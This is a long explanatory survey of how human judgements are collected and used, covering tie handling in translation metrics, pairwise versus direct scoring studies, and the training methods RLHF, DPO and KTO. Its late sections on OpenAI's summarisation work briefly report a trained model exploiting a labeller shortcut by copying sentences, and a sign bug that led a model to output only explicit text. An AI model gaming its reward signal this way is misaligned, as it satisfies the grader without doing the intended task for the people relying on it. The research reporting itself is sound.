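| WMT years | People prefer one translation, metric gives a tie | People give a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | Counts as a wrong order | Pair left out |
| 2013 | Pair left out | Pair left out |
| 2014–2016 | No credit, but the pair stays in the total | Pair left out |
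| 2021–2022 | No credit, with an adjusted total | No credit, with an adjusted total |
| Proposal by Deutsch and colleagues | Counts as wrong | Counts as right if the metric also gives a tie |

No earlier formula gave a metric credit for correctly scoring two translations as equally good. This became a serious problem as translation systems improved. In the 2022 data, people's scores tied for 53% of English–German translation pairs, 42% of Chinese–English and 44% of English–Russian. About three quarters of the English–German ties were between two translations with no errors.

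Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations, of which four are flawless, one has an error score of 1 and one has an error score of 2. One metric scores the four flawless translations equally but ranks the other two in the wrong order, so it is wrong about 1 of the 15 pairs. Another ranks every unequal pair correctly but gives the flawless translations four different scores, so it is wrong about 6 pairs. The formula WMT introduced in 2010 leaves out every pair that people tied, so it gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Deutsch and colleagues propose plain accuracy over all the pairs, which gives 93% and 60%.

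Most metrics produce scores with many decimals and almost never give an exact tie, so this accuracy measure would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each metric and treat any smaller difference in scores as a tie. The threshold resembles Rao and Kupper's for human raters, except that the researcher chooses the value that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

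These choices can change which metric ranks first. On the English–German data, a metric built on GPT-4 ranked first of 18 under the 2021–2022 formula, fifteenth under the 2010 formula, and sixth under the new proposal.

A weakness of the proposal is that calling every English–German pair a tie gets 53.4% accuracy, while the best real metric gets only 60.5%. The thresholds also do not always carry over from one year to the next. In Chinese–English, where people's scores tied for 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, a threshold chosen on one year's data did not suit the other year's.

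Deutsch and colleagues also assume that the human ties are real, because experts produce the MQM scores. This assumption holds when neither translation has errors. It is less certain when a translator scores each text separately, since they may notice an error in one translation and miss the same error in the other.

### The same translators in three tasks

Song and colleagues had professional translators judge the same outputs in three ways:

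- **Pointwise error marking.** The translator sees one translation and marks its errors, as in ordinary MQM.
- **Side-by-side error marking.** The translator sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both.
- **Side-by-side choice.** The translator sees two translations and picks one of five answers, "much better" or "better" for either side or "about the same", without marking errors.

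The texts were news items from WMT 2023, with 377 segments of one or more sentences for Chinese–English and 104 for English–German. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of systems that scored almost the same on an automatic metric, because the method matters most when systems are close. Eight translators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German. Each translation had the same three judges in all three tasks.

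To measure agreement, the researchers reduced every answer to "A is better", "equal" or "B is better" and computed Krippendorff's alpha. The last row of the table shows how many of the ten system pairs had a p-value below 0.05 in the researchers' significance test.

| | Pointwise error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
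| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Agreement is low throughout, and it improved substantially only for side-by-side error marking in English–German. For the simple choice, the task closest to what chatbot raters do, agreement rose by 0.02 in one language pair and by less than 0.01 in the other. Song and colleagues suggest that people who mark errors have a clearer basis for their verdict, while people who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads.

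Length also seems to matter. In English–German, alpha for the simple choice was 0.31 on the shortest third of segments, which averaged 11 tokens (roughly, words), and 0.16 on the longest third, which averaged 129. Pointwise error marking had a higher alpha on the long segments, at 0.23. There were only 36 long segments, and the Chinese–English results do not show the same reversal, but raters who compare two long chatbot replies may have similar trouble agreeing.

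#### Consistent error marking

The clearest benefit of side-by-side display is that translators treat the same mistake more consistently. If two systems both wrongly write "arabica", for example, a translator should mark the word in both translations. Song and colleagues found that showing the two translations together raised the rate of such consistent marking by about 38 percentage points, averaged over several definitions of "the same error".

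Some of this gain probably has another cause, because the rate also rose by about 19.5 points for pairs of systems that the translators had not seen side by side. Song and colleagues think that working side by side sharpens people's standards in general. But they collected the pointwise data in 2023 and the side-by-side data in 2024, and the translators worked on other projects in between. Extra practice could produce the same rise, and people's absolute standards can also drift over time. Before the change, the rates were almost identical for pairs that the translators later saw together and pairs that they did not, so the remaining 18 or 19 points are the best estimate of what seeing both translations at once contributed.

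Translators can be consistent and still inaccurate, since they can miss the same error twice. In Chinese–English, though, they marked more major accuracy errors side by side than in the pointwise task, and a check of 50 segments from one system found many such errors that they had not marked pointwise.

#### What the tie rates mean

Translators gave tied scores more often when they saw both translations together. Song and colleagues infer that pointwise marking produces false differences between translations that should tie, when a translator marks an error in one and overlooks it in the other.

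The percentages in the table describe the combined scores of three translators, so a tie can mean that all three saw no difference, or that one preferred A, one preferred B and one said "about the same". The simple choice has only five answers, so opposite verdicts cancel out easily, which may explain part of its high tie rate. This cannot explain the rise between the two kinds of error marking, because both use the same scoring formula.

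Song and colleagues also report the individual answers for one pair of English–German systems, ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y. Ties made up 17% of the answers in pointwise marking, 29% in side-by-side marking and 37% in the simple choice. This was the only one of the ten system pairs for which the tasks produced different winners. ONLINE-A did better in both kinds of error marking, while ONLINE-Y won the simple choice by a margin that could easily be chance.

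The researchers conclude that the simple choice is less able to detect subtle differences because of its ties, but their significance tests do not support this well. The simple choice separated eight of the ten system pairs, while each kind of error marking separated six. This may be because a single major error deducts five points, so a few bad segments make error scores noisy. The tests do not establish which verdicts were right, but a project that only needs a ranking would lose little by skipping the error marks.

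#### Cost and an excluded translator

Song and colleagues estimate that the simple choice costs about a third less than pointwise MQM. The figure appears in a footnote with no calculation, so it is a rough guide at best. It also depends on the number of comparisons, because a translator reads each output once if every system is compared with one other, but five times if every system is compared with five others.

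The Chinese–English results also rest on less data than the researchers collected. One translator marked far more errors than the others, so the researchers removed every segment that translator had judged. This left 220 of the 377 segments and 16 of the 38 documents. The decision is defensible, but it removed more than 40% of the segments because of one unusual translator.

### Is comparing easier and more reliable than scoring?

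Thurstone's law describes how to turn comparisons into distances. It does not show that people compare better than they score, though supporters of comparison often cite him. Testing that claim requires the same people to do both tasks with the same material. Anja Belz and Eric Kow compared rating scales with preference judgements in 2010, and Song and colleagues cite their paper to support the point that the choice of task affects how raters behave. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2023 that ratings and rankings contradicted each other on a substantial share of items, even when they came from the same annotators.

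When a person's scores contradict their side-by-side choice, the contradiction does not show which is wrong. The scale may be too coarse, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The person may also score a reply highly for its accuracy, then start to care about length when they see a shorter reply beside it.

#### Art experts who did both

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* offers the best evidence that comparing is more reliable than scoring. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored every painting of one kind from 1 to 5 and compared paintings in pairs, with a tie option. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the experts agreed. W was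 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

The comparisons also took far more work, since each expert made 3,060 of them but gave only 250 scores. Each painting's place in an expert's ranking depended on about 24 comparisons, rather than the single score it received under the other method. The researchers report that the advantage remained when both methods used the same number of judgements, so the amount of data does not explain all of it.

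Part of the gap may come from the scale. An expert who rates 50 paintings with only five scores must give tied scores to at least 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs, even if the expert sees a difference in every pair. A scale with more points might have narrowed the gap, but the study did not test one.

Comparisons gave a more consistent order, but an order does not show whether the best painting deserves a 5 or a 3. The researchers therefore used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points and fitted the ranking to them.

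#### When pairs take longer

Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, found in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* that comparing texts in pairs took much longer than scoring them. Participants judged eight short texts by four AI models. Those who scored each text on five-point scales needed 26 minutes on average, while those who compared the texts in pairs needed 61. Three of the five people who compared pairs called the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim.

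The comparison task took longer overall because it required more than three times as many answers. Participants judged on ten criteria, so the eight texts needed 80 scores, while the 28 possible pairs needed 280 comparisons. Each score took about 20 seconds and each comparison about 13. The difference in workload grows with the number of texts, since 20 texts need 20 rounds of scoring but make 190 pairs. A designer can avoid most of the extra work by comparing only some of the pairs and using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the rest.

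The speed of a comparison may also be misleading, because participants met each text seven times and had less to read on later occasions.

The study had only five participants per method and did not measure reliability, so it is weak evidence about which method gives better answers. GPT-4 ranked first overall with every method, while the order of the other models varied. Popp and colleagues calculate that comparing the eight texts would take 13 participants with direct scoring and 187 with pairwise testing. These estimates rely on effect sizes from the same small groups, so they are too unreliable for planning a budget.

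#### Several translations on one screen, each with a score

A task can show raters several translations at once and have them score each one instead of comparing them. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with professional translators and English–Japanese texts. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen at a time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two translators' scores | Average difference when one translator scored the same text twice | Errors marked per segment |
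|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing three translations per screen cut the time by 31% and brought different translators' scores closer together, but it did not make individual translators more consistent with themselves. Almost all of the time saving came from adding the second translation, presumably because the translator reads and understands the source only once.

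Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once. They expected people to find more errors this way, because spotting a mistake in one version helps in spotting it in another. But the translators marked fewer errors per segment than they did with one translation on the screen, and all ten systems received higher scores. Some of the saved time may therefore come from less thorough checking. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), an evaluation of language models as judges of translation, found a similar pattern. When shown two translations, the models ranked systems as well or better and the errors they marked were more often real, but they missed more errors.

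The other translations on the screen had little effect on a translation's score. Appearing with a stronger translation lowered the score by about half a point out of 100, and position made very little difference. The human translation ranked fifth when translators saw one text at a time and third when they saw three or four. The gaps were small, but the change is interesting because direct assessment had trouble with human translations.

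WMT itself seems to be going back to showing outputs together. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes software for such evaluations, cites WMT's 2026 findings in its reference list under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

Better instructions may help as much as showing extra translations. In a smaller experiment with different translators, Zouhar and colleagues showed one translation at a time and changed the instructions. The old instructions described four points on the scale in a few words each. The new ones had a tutorial, scores in steps of five, and a description of each range, such as "needs light proofreading" for 65 to 80. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, nearly as large a drop as from showing three translations. The new instructions made the work about 11% slower.

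## Clips of simulated robots, and why pairs became the standard for training

The translation studies used human judgements to find out which system was better, but developers also use such judgements to train systems. Much of today's practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a goal such as scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of short video clips.

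While the agent practised, software cut clips from its behaviour and sent them to people in pairs. The reward model kept learning from their answers, and the agent kept training on the rewards the model predicted. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any.

### Two clips and four arrow keys

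The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward formula, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check its progress. Contractors saw two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better one, up for "tie" or down for "can't tell".

Even the shortest clips took contractors a while to understand, but beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true. With single frames, the reward model would have needed many more comparisons to learn as much.

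An average answer took 3 to 5 seconds. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each Atari game used 5,500, which would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours at this speed, but Christiano and colleagues give five hours as the maximum, so the Atari contractors presumably worked at the faster end. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

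The researchers judged the quality of the human answers by also training agents on synthetic ones, which a program computed from the hidden reward formula. In robotics, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, except on one task, where they did better. On most Atari games, agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

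The method also taught behaviours that had no reward formula. After the researchers answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips.

### What the contractors had to look for

The instructions told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen", and then defined "better" for each task. For the one-legged robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, staying at a medium distance throughout counted as better than being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. Contractors comparing Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes. They then had to judge only what happened in the clip, ignoring the agent's remaining lives and level.

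These answers are therefore only partly "preferences" in the everyday sense. The contractors mostly applied the researchers' criteria, and the criteria affected what the agents learned. In the task where human answers beat synthetic ones, the instructions put standing upright first. The hidden formula also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for training. (Later experiments, which come up after the next section, changed the instructions for raters of similar clips.)

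The tie option had slightly different meanings for the contractors and the researchers. The paper describes a tie as a judgement that two clips are equally good, but the contractors' instructions reserved it for clips that "look about the same". Clips can look quite different and still be equally good. Ties also covered clips that both showed a failure, and the instructions for a task where a pendulum should point upwards included a warning that there would be many ties in which it had fallen in both clips.

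"Can't tell" was for clips that a contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. Atari contractors had to use it as little as possible. In the pendulum task, contractors had to give a preference in some of these cases, because the instructions ranked a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one off the screen.

### How each answer enters the loss

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's score. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the two clips' scores to calculate $P(A)$, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A.

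The software stores each answer as two weights, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, that add up to 1. A vote for A becomes 1 and 0, a vote for B becomes 0 and 1, and a tie becomes ½ and ½. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible over all the stored answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \ln P(A) - \mu_B \ln P(B)$$

The software never stores "can't tell" answers, so they have no effect on the model.

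Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Without this assumption, the formula would give such mistakes almost zero probability when the gap is large. The prediction therefore becomes $0.9\,P(A) + 0.05$, which always lies between 5% and 95%.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total 2 points higher than clip B. The plain formula then predicts an 88% chance of a vote for A.

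| Rater's answer | Stored weights (A, B) | Loss, plain formula | Loss with the 10% allowance | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 | Widens it |
| B | 0, 1 | 2.13 | 1.85 | Narrows or reverses it |
| Tie | ½, ½ | 1.13 | 1.01 | Pulls it towards zero |
| Can't tell | None | None | None | None |

The allowance matters more when the gap is large. If A scores 10 points higher than B and the rater picks B, the loss without the allowance is 10, and training may change the model a great deal because of what was probably a mistake. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed 3.0.

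The loss for a tie is exactly the average of the losses for the two votes. A tie is therefore equivalent to the half-vote described in earlier sections, and 100 ties have the same effect on training as 50 votes for each side. Unlike the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models, this model cannot estimate how often people see no difference. Half-votes also shrink the estimated gaps. This does less harm here than in a published ranking, because the researchers rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before training the agent, which undoes any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally.

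This treatment of ties is still in use. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), a study of reward learning from people's choices between pairs of states, codes "equivalent" as 0.5 in the same kind of loss but adds a setting for how much those answers count.

The four buttons are also still in use. In *MultiWorldBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people compare AI-generated videos of two players in one Minecraft world by choosing "A Better", "Tie", "B Better" or "Cannot Judge". As before, a tie counts as half a win and the score leaves out comparisons that nobody could judge. "Cannot Judge" is for missing content, failed playback or too little visual evidence, so it is narrower than the 2017 "can't tell", which contractors could also press when they were confused. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent confusion with 30 practice tasks and a screen that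 listed what to focus on and what to ignore for each question.

Leaving out these answers is reasonable when a video fails to load. It is riskier when the agent's behaviour causes the confusion, because the reward model then gets no feedback on the situations that people find hard to judge.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Before 2017, people who trained agents by hand often gave feedback on one behaviour at a time. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the software learns to predict those signals. In other systems, such as the one Patrick Pilarski and colleagues built in 2011 to control an artificial limb, the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach impossible for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of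 play.

The reward model solved that problem, and in principle it could have learned from scores instead of comparisons. Researchers had already used comparisons. In 2012, for example, Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole runs of an agent. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

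They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They give no figures for this. The translation and painting studies in the previous section did measure the difference, and found that comparing often helped only a little.

Christiano and colleagues used synthetic answers to test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons. One version learned which clip had the higher true reward, and another learned the exact reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better in robotics, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the software had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better. The exact rewards contained no human error, so the advantage in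 robotics came from the training method and doesn't show whether people are better at comparing clips than at scoring them.

### From robots to language models

Developers later applied the same method to chatbots and other language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good responses. They then have it write several responses to each prompt, ask people to compare them, and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes a different kind of reward, still describes reward models trained on pairs as the standard.

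The format succeeded partly because raters do not need a shared scale. A strict rater who would score two replies 3 and 2 presses the same button as a lenient one who would score them 5 and 4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Developers can therefore combine answers from hundreds of raters without working out how strict each one is.

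*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the case for comparisons when it says that a person cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Professional translators score paragraphs as part of their work, and in the study by Song and colleagues they agreed almost as well when marking errors in one translation as when choosing between two. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that comparisons are "often" easier to collect and more reliable.

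Another attraction is that the Bradley–Terry loss turns comparisons directly into a reward. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $r$ is the score from the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression, one of the most familiar methods in statistics, applied to reward differences. Training needs two responses at a time, but the finished model can score a single response, and reinforcement learning needs exactly that.

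As with other Bradley–Terry scores, however, only the differences between rewards have meaning. A response with a reward of 3.2 should be preferred to a response to the same prompt with a reward of 2.5, but may not be good.

Comparisons are also easy to set up, because a language model can write two responses to a prompt in seconds and the rater only has to choose between them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such judgements are often easier to collect than examples written by experts. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to having people write the responses, but a weaker reason to prefer them to scoring, since a rater can score a single response.

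Some developers now make pairs even when they have scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes methods that convert numerical ratings, including ratings from GPT-4, into preferences before training.

### Why direct preference optimisation takes pairs

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gave developers a mathematical reason to collect pairs. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

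The derivation starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is high reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. The ideal model for that goal has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it exactly would require summing over every response the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

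Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

With one response, the unknown $Z(x)$ is in the way. With two responses to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta \ln Z(x)$, and it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference, so the loss for a pair becomes

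$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.14, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses the preferred response is 53%. The loss is still high, so training will push the two probabilities further apart.

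The cancellation in DPO works only if both responses answer the same prompt. The two robot clips on a screen, by contrast, usually began from different situations. DPO's standard loss also needs a winner and a loser, so it cannot represent a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) proposes a version that accepts ties.

### What a comparison leaves out

A vote for response A does not record whether A is excellent or merely less bad than B, or how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that omitting the size of the difference is a fundamental flaw. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would prefer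 model A.

They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from such votes alone. Suppose two developers agree on the better response to every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their votes will be identical however many they cast, so any method that uses only the votes must choose the same model for both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

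The proof is sound, but developers can still specify what matters in other ways. For instance, they could give medical prompts more weight in training, though that would be a crude fix because two answers to a medical prompt can also differ only in style.

Defenders of comparisons can also reply that votes contain information about strength, because win rates show how far apart two responses are. Whitfill and Slocum answer that almost everyone would choose a reply without a spelling error over the same reply with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, but the second difference matters far more. A win rate measures how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it, not how important it is.

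They add that most datasets have only one vote per pair, so a pair's win rate can't be measured. This point is weaker, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs.

#### Asking for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to keep the two responses side by side but ask raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse one with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements and divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that raters who named large amounts would not dominate. The raters estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing the better response.

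In a small test, raters gave both simple votes and amounts on three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the version that used amounts was usually right in those. The information lost in simple votes therefore matters, though the votes were enough most of the time.

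The results from training a real chatbot are less convincing. On new pairs, ordinary DPO favoured the response that people preferred 51.1% of the time, and the new version did so 51.6% of the time. When pairs were weighted by the amounts, the new version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, as one would expect if it concentrates on bigger problems. Whitfill and Slocum also report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, an automatic test against GPT-4, but the win rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%.

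#### Working out the strength in other ways

Developers can also ask raters to mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one option. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), earlier experiments found that reward models learned more from these graded answers than from plain choices. Direct scores would record even more information, but as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, different raters use a scale differently, the problem comparisons were supposed to avoid.

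*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates strength of preference from clues that a project may already have, such as how quickly raters answered or how many agreed. It uses these clues only to rank comparisons from weak to strong, because the same response time means different things for different people and tasks. In tests, the method needed less data to learn well, but the response times were simulated, and the language-model test used agreement between raters.

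Such clues can mislead if a rater was slow or undecided for another reason. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a weak preference may mean that the responses were hard to evaluate, not that the rater was indifferent. If one of two long programs has a hidden bug, most raters may miss it and split evenly, although all would prefer the working program if they knew about the bug. Xing shows that votes alone generally cannot separate these explanations. In data from a perception task, response times and eye movements contained information that the votes lacked about the size of the difference.

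### Training on single labels

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) question whether training needs pairs. They call preference data scarce and expensive, and their method needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each response. A thumbs-up button in a chatbot could collect such labels during ordinary use.

KTO uses the same log ratio of probabilities as DPO, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it has no second response whose ratio it can subtract, so it compares the ratio with a baseline. The baseline represents how far the model has moved from the reference model on its responses in general. Training pushes the ratio above the baseline for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. To save computation, the software estimates the baseline by matching prompts with responses to other prompts. *SLIME* (2026) explains that developers can also weight the two labels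 differently if they have far more of one than the other.

With this format, a rater can label both responses to a prompt undesirable if both are bad. In a comparison, the rater would have to pick a misleading winner or call a tie.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment they trained KTO on only one response per prompt, which cut its training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's responses to the reference responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model, which had much more data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the two methods may be equally good.

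However, the labels in these experiments came from preference data, with the preferred response counted as desirable and the other as undesirable. People had therefore already compared the responses, even when KTO used only one of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that this conversion is naive. A user's thumbs-up may be noisier, because users have different standards and nothing to compare the reply with.

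Other researchers have since used KTO where pairs are inconvenient. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses labels on single responses to train diffusion language models, which generate text differently from most chatbots.

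## Comparing summaries: what raters read, and what the screen helps them see

A contractor comparing two robot clips can hardly avoid watching them, because each lasts only a second or two. Comparing two summaries of an article properly takes more effort, because the rater has to read the article and both summaries. A rater who only skims the article can still click a button, and the data file will look the same as if they had read it properly.

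OpenAI ran into this problem in its first attempt to train language models on human comparisons, and changed the task for its second. Other researchers have since tried to help raters by redesigning the screen, with mixed results.

### Four summaries and a shortcut

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid description. The other two were to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit.

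Labellers from the company Scale AI saw each text with four outputs and picked the best one, which made better use of the time they spent reading the text. The reward model gives each output a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks output $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A pick from four outputs shows that one beat the other three, but not how those three rank.

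An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped the ratings because good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's output changed. Careless labellers could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy when most scores were 7 or 8.

The instructions for summaries were short. Labellers had to read the text and select the best summary. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one contained information not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 example comparisons. The written instructions did not discourage copying.

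After training on 60,000 labels, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences to the trained model's summaries for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

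Copying has the advantage that a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the trained models, and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For models trained on human-written summaries instead, the figures were 8 and 19. The labellers may therefore just have followed the instructions, which penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

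Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this explained everything, because the labellers also strongly preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying. Finding a sentence in an article takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase of it is fair.

The quality checks failed to catch this. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. These questions can expose random clicking, but not a shortcut that the trusted labellers also use. The researchers also trained the model as answers came in, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeller's answers by the time anyone identified the problem.

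An accident showed how thoroughly a reward model can learn an instruction given to labellers. In the task about cheerful text, labellers had to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward overnight, and by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues also questioned whether "which is best?" was the right question. The summaries often had different faults, and even honest labellers, including the researchers, weighed them differently. They suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which problem is worse but still agree that both are real.

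### Reading the summary before the post

In their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues defined quality more precisely. A good summary faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary. Labellers therefore had to read the summaries first, on a separate screen without the original post, and write down what they took each one to mean (a "naive interpretation"). They compared the summaries only after doing this.

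The order matters because someone who has just read a post can fill the gaps in a summary without noticing them. In one of the paper's posts, a young man is about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". A labeller who has read the post will probably understand this correctly, but anyone else could easily think that he has just come out of a long relationship and is dating again.

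The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance:

1. Essence, or how well the summary represents the post
2. Clarity
3. Accuracy
4. Purpose, or whether the summary does the same job as the post
5. Conciseness
6. Style, which should match the post

The instructions included no rule for weighing one quality against another. Labellers had to learn how to do this through practice and feedback, so another team could use the same instructions and still get different judgements.

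Labellers used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better, not how much better it was. A labeller could be very sure that A was slightly better than B. The reward model's loss used only which summary the labeller preferred. Discarding the less confident answers made the reward model less accurate.

#### Training and feedback

New labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

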